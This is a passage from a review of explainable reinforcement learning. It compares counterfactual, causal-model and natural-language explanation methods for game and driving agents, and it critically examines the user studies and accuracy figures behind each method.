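The method needs only frames labelled with the agent's actions, so it works without access to the agent's network. But the generator is therefore trained to produce frames that the discriminator assigns to the target action, and the agent may act differently on those frames.

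Huber and colleagues compared the two methods on three Pac-Man agents and on the two Space Invaders agents from the earlier study. Validity is the share of frames that made the agent take the target action.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson | Pixel values unchanged, GANterfactual-RL | Pixel values unchanged, Olson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, blue ghosts | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
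| Pac-Man, power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Pac-Man, survival | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

GANterfactual-RL was also faster, taking about 0.01 seconds per frame compared with 0.02 to 6.2 seconds. Validity for the blue-ghost agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent when duplicate training frames were left in and the actions were not balanced.

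The Pac-Man agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents had six, so frames that triggered actions at random would produce the target action 20 or 17 per cent of the time. The older method did no better for most of the agents. Yet for the same two Space Invaders agents, its frames had helped 27 of 30 people find the flawed one. Most of the explanations were probably false, but they were useful because participants only had to notice that the ship never changed. They could see this regardless of which action a frame would trigger.

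The validity figures also have a weakness. Both methods generate a single frame, but the agents need four, so Huber and colleagues gave each agent four copies of that frame. Nothing moves in such an input, which may be why some frames failed the validity test.

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, reran both methods on other agents and ranked them very differently. With DQN agents, the older method's validity was 100 per cent on both Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, while GANterfactual-RL's was 30 and 37 per cent. But the older method produced repeated scenes, and in Ms. Pac-Man it changed 90 per cent of the pixels. A generator could score perfectly on validity by learning one convincing picture for each action, which would explain nothing about the frame in question.

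The researchers' own method, SAFE-RL, generates all four frames and uses a saliency map to discourage changes to parts of the screen that matter little to the agent. It changed fewer pixels than either rival method in these two games, and its validity was 46 per cent in one and 42 per cent in the other. Its results depend on the saliency map being accurate, and the researchers did not test it on people.

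### What does each Pac-Man agent value?

In a harder task than finding a blind spot, Huber and colleagues also asked people to choose up to two objects that mattered most to each of the three Pac-Man agents. One agent had learned from the normal score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most, another from a reward only for eating power pills, and the third from a reward for each step survived. For each agent, participants saw five frames, with a slider that gradually turned each frame into its counterfactual. They scored a point for an agent if they picked the right object and no wrong one, though picking Pac-Man himself did not count against them.

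The average score out of three was 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method's frames and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL's, which was significantly better than both alternatives. However, the researchers excluded 7 of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and nobody in the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion, never looking at the counterfactuals, could only apply to the groups that had them. The comparison may therefore favour GANterfactual-RL by leaving out its least attentive participants.

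Despite the better understanding, the groups did not differ significantly when participants had to pick the agent that would score more points or survive longer. That choice also requires knowing the game, since an agent that hunts blue ghosts may outscore one that lives longer. Counterfactuals did not make participants more satisfied either. The group without them gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.20 from the group that saw the older method's frames. Some participants complained about visual flaws.

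### Frames that play would never reach

An altered screen can look normal but show a situation that could not arise from the current one. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, object that two states may look alike yet be many moves apart, or have no route between them. Advice to bring about such a state is useless. Even a reachable state can mislead if the agent would never go there. If an agent always collects the blue key, it doesn't help much to learn that it would have gone to the door after collecting the red one.

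RACCER therefore searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent chooses the target action. It builds a tree of possible futures in the game's simulator and scores sequences higher if they are short, likely under the agent's policy, and reliable when the game involves chance. Every state it finds can occur in the game, and it keeps only those where the agent chooses the target action.

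The researchers tested RACCER on a small grid where an agent must shoot a dragon. All the states it produced were valid, compared with 58 per cent of GANterfactual-RL's. But it found an answer for only 75 per cent of the requests, mostly because a well-trained agent would never take some of the requested actions. People predicted the agent's actions correctly 76.2 per cent of the time after seeing RACCER's examples and 70.9 per cent of the time after seeing GANterfactual-RL's, a small but significant difference. RACCER's examples were no more helpful than GANterfactual-RL's for choosing between two agents with different priorities. The study had no group without explanations, and the grid did not suit GANterfactual-RL, which is designed for images.

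Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, put these methods into a software library, EARL. It contains a version of GANterfactual-RL for lists of numbers, RACCER's tree search, and two variants of RACCER that use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters action sequences and keeps the best ones. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind looks for past actions that would have done so.

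They tested the library on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, where the agent decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. Each state has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station.

| Method | Plausible states | Features changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | under 0.001 s |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 31% | 191 s |
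| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 s |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 s |

GANterfactual-RL also needed about 16 hours of training beforehand. An implausible state was one that broke a simple rule, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for. The search methods were very unlikely to produce such a state, because they only visit states that the simulator produces. They are weaker at keeping changes small. Even the tree search altered about 12 of the 38 features on average, and a user would still have to work out which of the 12 affected the decision. The researchers did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

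This difficulty is likely to arise in Ms. Pac-Man too. A few moves later, the ghosts have moved and some dots have gone, whether or not they influenced her decision to turn. Removing one ghost and nothing else may be impossible in play, but it tests more cleanly whether that ghost mattered. Using an unreachable state is therefore a serious fault in advice about what to do next, but a much smaller one in a diagnosis of the agent.

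*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) allows unreachable states for this reason. It describes a state by named variables instead of pixels, and counts each step along a numerical scale, or each swap of one category for another, as one unit of change. It tries all states one unit away, then works outwards until the action changes, so it always finds the smallest change. It also maps the connected region of states around the original in which the action stays the same.

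In a taxi game, a trained DQN agent picked up a passenger at its location. The surrounding region where it chose the same action contained just 3 states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action, which makes sense because a pickup works only when the two are together. For a decision to drive south, the region had 125 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drove north from the same place, and any single change altered its decision. The method gives exact answers, but the smallest change depends on the variables the user chooses, and the method would be hard to apply to a raw Atari screen.

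*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning (2024)* instead looks for changes that would *not* alter the action, as in "even if the ghost were closer, she would still go left". In a preliminary study, users liked such explanations but did not prefer methods designed for agents over methods adapted from image and data classifiers.

### Changing the actions instead of the screen

Other methods keep the starting situation and look for different actions that would have led to a better result. *ACTER (2024)* uses an evolutionary algorithm to find several ways an agent could have avoided a failure. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest changes to a series of insulin doses that would have kept a simulated patient's blood sugar closer to its target. In their example, the original doses earned a reward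 of 12.8 over an hour, and a slightly different series earned 13.7 while following a rule about the dose at low blood sugar.

These explanations avoid implausible pictures, but they show only what the agent should have done. A doctor could learn from one that a smaller dose would have worked better, but not why the agent chose the larger one.

Counterfactual explanations also depend on knowing what would have happened. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) give the example of a model of sepsis treatment learned from limited data. According to the best estimate, changing one dose would have saved the patient, but another model that fits the data equally well may predict the same bad outcome whatever the dose. Their method calculates upper and lower limits for the probability of each event across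 all the models the data allow, then looks for the fewest changes of action that would achieve the desired result even in the worst case.

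## Can a causal model explain an agent's choices?

A counterfactual can show that an outcome depended on a ghost or a dose of medicine, but it leaves out the steps between the change and the outcome. A causal model includes those steps by specifying which variables influence which others, so an explanation can trace an action's effects all the way to the reward.

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables joined by equations, each of which gives the value of one variable from its direct causes. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use scurvy as an example. Eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, and vitamin C prevents scurvy, so

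vitamin C = f₁(fruit, U₁) and scurvy = f₂(vitamin C, U₂),

where U₁ and U₂ stand for everything the model leaves out. Fruit is missing from the second equation because it affects scurvy only through vitamin C. A drawing with an arrow from each cause to its effect is called a causal graph.

The equations allow two calculations that correlations alone do not. An *intervention* fixes one variable, for instance by giving every sailor fruit, and recalculates the rest. The resulting scurvy rate can differ from the rate among sailors who happened to eat fruit, since those sailors may have been richer and healthier to begin with. A *counterfactual* changes a variable in a single case. For a sailor who ate meat and fell ill, it keeps his U₁ and U₂, replaces the meat with fruit, and recalculates whether he would have stayed healthy.

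### Arrows that carry actions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapts these models to agents. In its *action influence model*, each arrow is labelled with an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that can change it. The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players put up buildings, train soldiers and attack an enemy base. The agent has four actions, and nine variables describe its situation.

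When the agent builds a supply depot, the new number of depots depends on the number of workers. When it trains a marine, the size of its army depends on the numbers of depots and barracks. These chains of dependence end in the variables that bring reward, which are the numbers of enemy units and buildings the agent has destroyed.

The researchers draw the arrows by hand, and a program learns the equations. During training, the program stores each step of play as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. It then fits a regression to the stored steps, updating only the equations for the action taken. For example, a step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation that predicts depots from workers.

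To answer "why did the agent build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. More depots lead to a larger army, which leads to more destroyed enemies. A long chain could overwhelm the reader, so the program keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the reward, and the reward variables. This chain is short enough that the program keeps all of it.

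Suppose the agent has 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units. It builds a depot, and the user asks a "why not" question: why didn't it build barracks? The program works out the conditions in which barracks would have been the better choice, which include having 3 depots, and keeps only the variables that differ from the actual state. It then prints that building a depot is more desirable "to have more Supply Depots", since the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

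That sentence leaves out the 1 and the 3, which are the most informative part. The 3 is also hard to derive from the paper's formal definition, which recalculates only the variables that come after barracks in the chain, and depots are not among them.

### A test on 120 people

Madumal and colleagues first tested on six tasks whether their models could predict an agent's next action. For each equation, the program calculates how much its variable would change, then predicts the action linked to the largest change. This assumes that a good agent chooses the action with the largest effect.

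Accuracy ranged from about 57 per cent for BipedalWalker to about 95 per cent for StarCraft II. BipedalWalker is a two-legged robot whose continuous actions the model could not handle properly. The researchers did not report the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common action, so it is hard to judge how good 95 per cent is.

They then divided 120 people evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five clips of the StarCraft agent. One group got no explanations, while the other three could ask "why" and "why not" questions about the agent's actions. The "relevant variable" group got answers such as "action A is likely to increase variable P". The remaining two groups got causal explanations, and one of them saw a more detailed graph that broke the actions down into smaller ones.

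Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1, and a wrong answer scored 0.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, detailed graph | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed graph was not significantly better than either. These p-values come from the paper's table of comparisons, and its text swaps them.

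A score of 10.90 corresponds to about five and a half correct predictions out of eight. People who had no explanation made just over four, so the gain was modest. Participants did slightly worse on the four clips that required them to combine chains they had seen separately.

The explanations had no significant effect on any of the four trust ratings. The researchers suggest that the agent may have been an untrustworthy player, in which case more trust would have been a mistake.

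### A good action or the agent's reason?

These results show that the explanations were useful for predicting the agent's actions, but not that they accurately described how the agent chose them. The same group made this criticism in its next paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The structural equations describe the environment, not the policy. They can show that an action has good effects, but the agent may have chosen it for another reason.

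For example, a strong StarCraft agent and a weak one could have almost the same equations, because both play a game in which a larger army destroys more enemies. If the weak agent built a depot for no good reason, the program would still give a sensible reason for it. The test of accuracy has a related weakness, because its rule for predicting actions does not use the policy. The rule works only to the extent that the agent happens to do whatever changes the variables most.

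*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) takes a more direct approach. It turns the procedure that solves the decision problem into a structural causal model, according to the summary by Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. The model's variables are then those of the decision procedure. This suits an agent that calculates its choice by known steps, but a deep network's steps are what need explaining.

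The distal explanation model instead adds a copy of the policy. Its other new part deals with *distal actions*, which are future actions that the current action enables. The idea came from 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about StarCraft agents. They often mentioned such actions, as in building barracks so that the agent "can then train soldiers". Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For instance, water from a storm enables ice to form, and the ice causes a fall.

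An explanation now has three ingredients:

- A decision tree, trained to copy the agent's choices, gives the conditions that led to the action, such as having more than two barracks.
- The causal graph gives the goal, and the program drops any condition that is not on the causal chain for the action.
- A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence of earlier states and actions, predicts the distal action.

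When the agent trains a marine, the older method explains that it does so to have more units, because the goal is to destroy enemies. The new method adds that the army is below its "optimal number" of 18 and that training a marine enables an attack. For "why not" questions, the program moves a threshold variable just past the point where the tree would choose differently. In one example, it compares the actual 3 barracks with 1.99 barracks, although a game can only have a whole number of them.

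The tree predicted the agents' actions better than the equations did in all six tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. For the equations, it gives the result from the most accurate of three kinds for each task.

| Task | Structural equations | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| Mountain Car | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| Taxi | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1 | 72.8 |
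| BipedalWalker | 56.9 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 |

These trees were small, with one end point for each action, so they were also easy to read. But dropping conditions that are not on the causal chain could hide the most important faults. A tree that copied one of Greydanus and colleagues' hint-pixel agents would contain the hint as a condition. The program would delete that condition because the hint has no effect on the game, and the explanation would make a cheating agent look sensible.

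### Ninety people and three scenarios

In a study from the same paper, 90 people each saw three StarCraft scenarios, with a different kind of explanation for each. They predicted the agent's next action in the adversarial scenario, where it attacked an enemy base, and in the rescue scenario, where it searched for a missing unit. In the collaborative scenario, they chose their own next action to help the agent build something. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

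| Explanation | Adversarial | Rescue | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 62 | 46 |
| Causal | 53 | 71 | 50 |
| Distal | 60 | 80 | 81 |

(The paper gives the adversarial score for causal explanations as 53 per cent in one comparison and 50 per cent in another.)

Distal explanations were significantly better than none in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the older causal ones only in the collaborative scenario. The difference there was large, at 81 per cent against 50. The researchers leave the reason open. One plausible reason is that people who have to help an agent need to know what it is preparing to do, which is the information a distal explanation provides.

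The study also weakens the earlier result. Causal explanations had a significant advantage over no explanation in only one scenario, the adversarial one, and that advantage fell just short of significance in a second test, a t-test (p = 0.056).

### Who draws the graph?

In both methods, somebody must draw the causal graph before the program can learn anything. Madumal and colleagues argue that deciding the direction of the arrows is much easier than modelling the whole environment, and that the decisions can be checked against data. This is reasonable for nine variables. But the distal paper concedes that drawing graphs by hand may become infeasible in larger domains, and Saulières names the handmade graph as the method's shortcoming. The graph also limits the explanations, because no answer can mention an influence if the designer omitted its arrow.

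Another problem is that the method needs variables that mean something to a person, such as "number of barracks", and the brightness of one pixel does not qualify. None of these tests used Atari pixels. Applying the method to Ms. Pac-Man would first require a program that turns the screen into variables such as the distance to each ghost. The explanation would then depend on those variables being accurate and on the agent's network using something like them.

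Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed the need to draw the causal graph by hand. Their world model, which predicts what will follow from a state and an action, learns the graph from data. For each pair of variables, a statistical test checks whether the current value of the first helps to predict the next value of the second when the current values of all variables except the first are known. If it does, the program draws an arrow from the first to the second.

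A network with attention weights then estimates how strongly each arrow matters under each action, and the program ignores the weak arrows. To explain an action, the program simulates several steps of play, using the agent's policy to choose the later actions, and highlights every path from the action to a reward.

In one example, a StarCraft task, the agent earned a point for each marine it built. The researchers reduced the game's hundreds of variables to six and defined the actions as choices of what to build. From experience alone, the program learned several rules of the game, including that barracks require a supply depot and that the number of depots limits the number of marines. The highlighted paths therefore showed that building depots both made barracks possible and raised the limit on marines.

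But the graph had no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the money. Yu and colleagues say this is because the agent built too few workers during training for the link to show up in the data. A learned graph can therefore be wrong about the game because the agent explored too little. A missing arrow may help somebody debug the agent, but it will mislead a user who takes the graph for the rules of the game.

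To measure accuracy, they built a small environment with misleading correlations and known causes. Their method identified 99.3 per cent of the causal dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0 per cent for attention weights without the statistical tests. In StarCraft, attention weights alone led to claims such as the number of supply depots naturally increasing with time.

They also used the model to train agents, which learned about as well as agents trained with ordinary, unreadable world models. They argue that explanations are more faithful to an agent when they come from a model that helped train it. This is partly right, because errors in the model would have influenced what the agent learned. But the trained policy is still a neural network that turns states into actions without using the graph, so the graph shows what the policy learned from, not how it selects actions.

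### Later attempts to learn the graph

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) raise a different objection to action influence models: they explain little about games with many units. Such a model will always have an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" because attacking is all those units can do, and anyone watching the game can see that. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for causes among higher-level variables, such as how many units of each kind each side has in the strategy game MicroRTS.

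For every ordered pair of variables, their program fits a statistical model and estimates how much raising the first would change the second while the rest stay the same. It draws an arrow if nearly all the estimates have the same sign. A global graph covers many games, and a local graph shows the strength of each influence in one situation. In one example, a chain of arrows leads from barracks to archers to fewer heavy enemy units, and an archer later destroys a heavy unit.

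The local graphs predicted the agents' actions with between 86 and 91 per cent accuracy in four tasks. An ordinary decision tree was more accurate in CartPole (94.1 against 91.4 per cent) but less accurate in the other three, with the largest gap in a small version of MicroRTS (80.3 against 86.0 per cent).

Eight experienced strategy-game players also predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS. They gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the local graphs, and 4 out of 8 with Shapley-based scores for each feature and access to earlier states. The researchers treat the study as exploratory because it was small. One player was confused at first by two arrows that formed a loop, with archers reducing heavy units and heavy units reducing archers, until the experimenter helped clarify that this was a trade-off in what to build.

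The estimates are causal only if the variables include everything that influences both the supposed cause and its effect. Zhang and colleagues assume that they do, but unit counts omit the units' positions, which matter greatly in a game where most units can attack only neighbouring squares. If the agent trained archers mainly when its army was already well placed, the graph might show the effect of the position as an effect of the archers. Experts still have to name the variables. The researchers present their graphs as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour and do not claim to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

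*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a structural causal model was learned alongside the policy. The resulting importance scores varied 82 per cent less than random scores. This is weak evidence that the model explains the agent's choices, because almost any systematic method would give steadier scores than random numbers, and steady scores can still be wrong.

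### Running the scene again

Gyevnar and colleagues do without a fixed graph. They study self-driving cars in traffic, where a graph of every influence between vehicles could become too large to use and would often need recalculating. Their method, CEMA, needs only a simulator that can continue a scene in different plausible ways. It works in three steps:

1. Rewind the scene to a moment before the action in question.
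2. Simulate many continuations (100 in their tests), in which the other vehicles may behave differently, and record whether the car still takes the action.
3. Rank the possible causes by how closely they go together with the action across the continuations.

In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. CEMA gives two kinds of reason for the lane change. To find its purpose, CEMA compares the average rewards in continuations with and without the lane change. The largest difference is in the time to the destination. To find what prompted the lane change, CEMA fits a simple classifier that predicts it from the vehicles' behaviour. CEMA's explanation is that the other vehicle is slower and is braking to turn right.

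The objection to action influence models applies less here, because the car makes its own decision in every simulated continuation. If its planner ignored the vehicle in front, the car's lane changes would not correlate with that vehicle's behaviour, and CEMA would rank that vehicle low as a cause. But CEMA still relies on correlations. If two vehicles always braked together in the simulations, CEMA could not identify which one the car was responding to.

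CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in four scenarios. It still found the main causes in a version of the lane-change scene with 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant. But the car used a planner that searches through simulated futures, so these results do not show how well CEMA would explain a deep network.

In a first survey, 54 people wrote their own explanations of the car's behaviour. In a second, 200 people rated a mix of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones. They rated CEMA's slightly higher on a five-point scale, but the difference was significant only when CEMA's explanations were unlabelled.

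Half of the participants reported their trust in self-driving cars before reading the explanations and half afterwards. Trust was slightly but significantly higher among those asked afterwards. The paper attributes this difference to CEMA, although this group had also read human explanations. As Gyevnar and Towers later stressed, such ratings record only opinions, and the study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the car's behaviour.

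*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor called AXIS, in which a language model queries the simulator. The model can add or remove a vehicle, force a vehicle to act differently, or check what a vehicle was doing at a given time. It does this for several rounds, revising its explanation after each result.

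In ten driving scenarios, AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7 per cent for all five language models tested. It also improved predictions of the car's goal by 23 per cent for four of them. But another language model judged the correctness and made the predictions, so the results do not show that AXIS helps people.

### Would a good agent contain the causal model anyway?

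If an agent's policy already reflected the causes at work in its environment, a causal model of the environment would also describe something about the agent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, under strict conditions, the policy does reflect those causes. For almost all decision problems that meet the paper's assumptions, knowing the best policy for every mixture of a broad set of changes to the environment is enough to reconstruct the causal graph of everything that influences the reward. The proof gradually shifts the mixture from one change to another and uses the point at which the best decision switches.

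An agent that always acted optimally under such changes would therefore have to encode the causal structure in its policy in some form. The Atari agents that Blüml and colleagues tested were far from optimal, since they got worse at most games even though most of the changes were meant to make play easier. For such agents, a correct causal graph of the game is not evidence of what the policy has learned.

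## Are explanations written in ordinary language true to the agent?

Most people would rather read "I moved left to get away from the ghost" than study a saliency map or a causal graph. Some causal methods fill in templates to turn their results into sentences. Other methods produce freer sentences, either by imitating human players or by using a large language model, a neural network trained to write on huge amounts of text. People easily believe such sentences, even if nothing connects them to the agent.

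### Frogger players thinking aloud

In Frogger, the player guides a frog through traffic and then across a river on floating logs. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a network to explain each of an agent's moves in the game as a human player might, in ordinary language. Their later papers call such an explanation a *rationale*.

Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs of a move and a remark. Spontaneous remarks have no single correct wording to test a network against, so the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences like the players' remarks. The rule that applies depends on the state before the move, the move and the state after it.

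They then trained an encoder-decoder network, a design that translation programs also use. The encoder reads the two states and the move as a string of symbols and compresses them into a list of numbers. The decoder turns that list into a sentence, one word at a time.

A program scored each new sentence by finding the most similar sentence in the grammar and checking whether it came from the rule that applied. The researchers compared the network with a baseline that always used the most common rule. The table shows the share of correct sentences on three maps.

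| Share of the map filled with cars or logs | Network | Most common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 |

(The program discarded sentences that resembled nothing in the grammar, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they counted as errors.)

The network had learned which kind of remark suits which situation. But the correct answers came from rules about what players say, so the test measured how well the network imitates players, not whether its sentences are true of the agent. The network's input also included the state after the move, which the agent had not yet seen when it chose the move.

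In a second experiment, 53 people imagined being trapped under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food. They watched three robots make identical moves. One gave rationales, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numerical values of its options. People ranked the first robot significantly higher than the other two, and the second significantly higher than the third. One participant said the first robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

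The study shows that people like to hear a reason, but it doesn't show that they can tell a true reason from a false one, because neither of the other robots gave a reason in words. The numbers came last, though they were probably the closest of the three to what the agent used to choose its moves.

### Two kinds of rationale

For *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 explanations from 60 players, enough to train a network without a grammar. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds while the player explained the move aloud. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text straight away or while reviewing the whole game at the end.

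The researchers trained two versions of the network. The *focused-view* generator receives only the 7-by-7 squares around the frog, which was all their agent needed to learn the game. The *complete-view* generator receives the whole board. For the same move to the right, the focused-view sentence mentions cars to the left and in front, while the complete-view sentence explains that a more central position leaves more time to react.

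In the first study, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales. One was a random choice from the players' explanations, one came from a generator, and one was a player's explanation that three researchers had picked as the best for that move. Half of the participants saw focused-view rationales and half saw complete-view ones. They rated on a five-point scale whether each rationale

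- made them confident in the character's ability (confidence),
- looked as if a person had made it (human-likeness),
- adequately justified the action (adequate justification), and
- helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did (understandability).

The generated rationales scored significantly higher than the random ones on all four questions, and the best human rationales scored higher still. The paper shows the average ratings only in a plot, but its statistical model gives a coefficient of 1.90 for the difference between generated and random rationales (p < 0.001). Random rationales are easy to outscore because they often mention objects that aren't there. People seem to have rated the three rationales relative to one another, since the same human rationales scored lower beside complete-view rationales than beside focused-view ones.

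Human players made the moves in the videos, but participants rated how well a rationale helped them understand "the agent". Their ratings therefore can't be evidence that the rationales were true to any agent.

In the second study, 65 people compared the two kinds of rationale directly.

| Which rationale would you prefer? | Focused-view | Complete-view |
|---|---|---|
| For confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 |
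| After a mistake | 17 | 46 |
| After unexpected behaviour | 18 | 45 |

All three preferences for the complete view were significant. Participants said that these rationales showed more planning and awareness of the surroundings. But in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020), two of the same researchers write that they expected the complete-view generator to use information that the agent was not considering. A complete-view rationale could mention a truck outside the agent's window, for example. One participant preferred complete-view rationales after a mistake because they would make it possible to "fix a problem within that reasoning", but if the agent never took the truck into account, the rationale would not describe the agent's reasoning.

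### What is a rationale for?

The main objection to both generators is that they learn to explain moves from the reasons people give. Their input describes the board and the move but includes nothing from inside the agent, such as its Q-values. Two agents that make the same move on the same board therefore get the same explanation, even if they learned from different rewards. For example, a generator trained on people playing Ms. Pac-Man might well say that an agent that only chases dots was escaping from a ghost, because players would give that reason.

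The researchers accept much of this, and write in the 2017 paper that rationales "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". They argue that people often lack conscious access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when asked, yet listeners still learn something from these made-up reasons. Rationales are also quick to produce and easy for non-experts to follow, which suits somebody working beside a robot. The researchers suggest adding other kinds of explanation when accuracy matters more.

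This is a fair defence of rationales as a way to make a machine pleasant to work with, but it is less convincing as support for the papers' claim that rationales give insight into the agent. A reason that a person invents can be informative because the speaker and the listener have similar aims and abilities, but the 2017 paper notes that learning algorithms don't learn Frogger the way people do. The studies didn't ask anyone to predict an agent's next move or find a fault, so they didn't test whether the rationales are useful. Participants in the second study wanted the rationales for diagnosis, where a plausible but false reason can do harm.

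### Giving a language model the agent's data

With large language models, researchers don't need to collect players' remarks and can give the model data from the agent. *TalkToAgent*, by Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), uses five language-model agents to match a user's question to a suitable explanation tool, run the tool and put the result into words. Such an explanation can be wrong if the tool is wrong or if the language model misreports the tool's output.

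Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, measured such errors on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on Lunar Lander. They prompted the language model with the rules of the game, a list of common mistakes, the current state and the agent's action. They also included a score for how much each feature of the state contributed to the decision, calculated with integrated gradients.

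Experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on two scales. *Soundness* means the explanation is correct about the effects of the action and connects them to the agent's goal. *Fidelity*, in this paper's narrower sense, means the explanation mentions the features with the highest contribution scores. An explanation that scores 0 for soundness also gets 0 for fidelity.

The researchers tried three methods. The first used a single prompt to have the model work through the decision step by step. The second had the model repeatedly criticise, revise and score its explanation, and kept the best version. The third trained the model further on 500 checked explanations for each game, written by another model, o1-preview. The table gives the average fidelity for Lunar Lander.

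| Language model | Single prompt | Critique and revision | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.87 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.36 | 1.51 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.18 | 1.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.81 |

Soundness scores were similar. The weaker models often got the physics wrong, for instance by reversing the effect of an engine, although the prompt included the relevant rules. Critique helped the smallest models less than further training did, probably because they were poor critics. When DeepSeek R1 did the criticising and scoring instead, Llama 8B's fidelity rose from 1.00 to 1.83.

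All seven models are now old, and o1-preview already had full marks, so this test can no longer separate good explainers from better ones. Full marks are also weaker evidence of fidelity than they seem, because the prompt contained the contribution scores and a model could earn a fidelity of 2 by working the top features into a correct account of the physics. The scores came from integrated gradients, and the language model can't check whether the features they rank highest drove the decision.

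A more serious problem is that the soundness scale assumes the agent acts sensibly. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation that the agent "pushes left to move away from the pad" scores 0 because it contradicts the goal of landing. But a badly trained agent might do exactly that. The true explanation would then get no marks for soundness or fidelity, while a false one that made the agent look competent could get full marks.

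### Reading the data or remembering the game

Lunar Lander is a standard exercise, and language models' training data probably includes a great deal about it. A model could therefore write a plausible account of a crash without using the data it was given. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, tested for this by hiding the game's identity from the model.

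The researchers collected 44 failures of a DQN agent in Lunar Lander and gave three language models the last 50 steps of each, with the state, action and reward at every step. In the disguised version, they removed every mention of "Lunar Lander" and reversed the order in which the state appeared. GPT-5 then marked the models' explanations. To mark them for correctness, it compared them with an explanation written by a person.

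When the game was disguised, explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored lower on correctness on average, but were rated more concise and at least as helpful. Explanations from DeepSeek-R1 scored better on every measure, including correctness. This is consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relying partly on memorised information about the game, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the data.

The evidence is fairly weak, however. The changes were modest, and the researchers doubt that their disguise fully hid the game. GPT-5 also graded its own output as well as that of the other models. Finally, anyone would find a crash harder to explain without knowing that the numbers describe a spacecraft trying to land, so a drop in correctness doesn't prove that a model ignored the data.

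Even a correct answer would explain only part of what happened, because the models were given a record of the agent's behaviour but nothing from its network. That record could show that the lander crashed because it tilted too far, but not why the policy fired the engine that tilted it.

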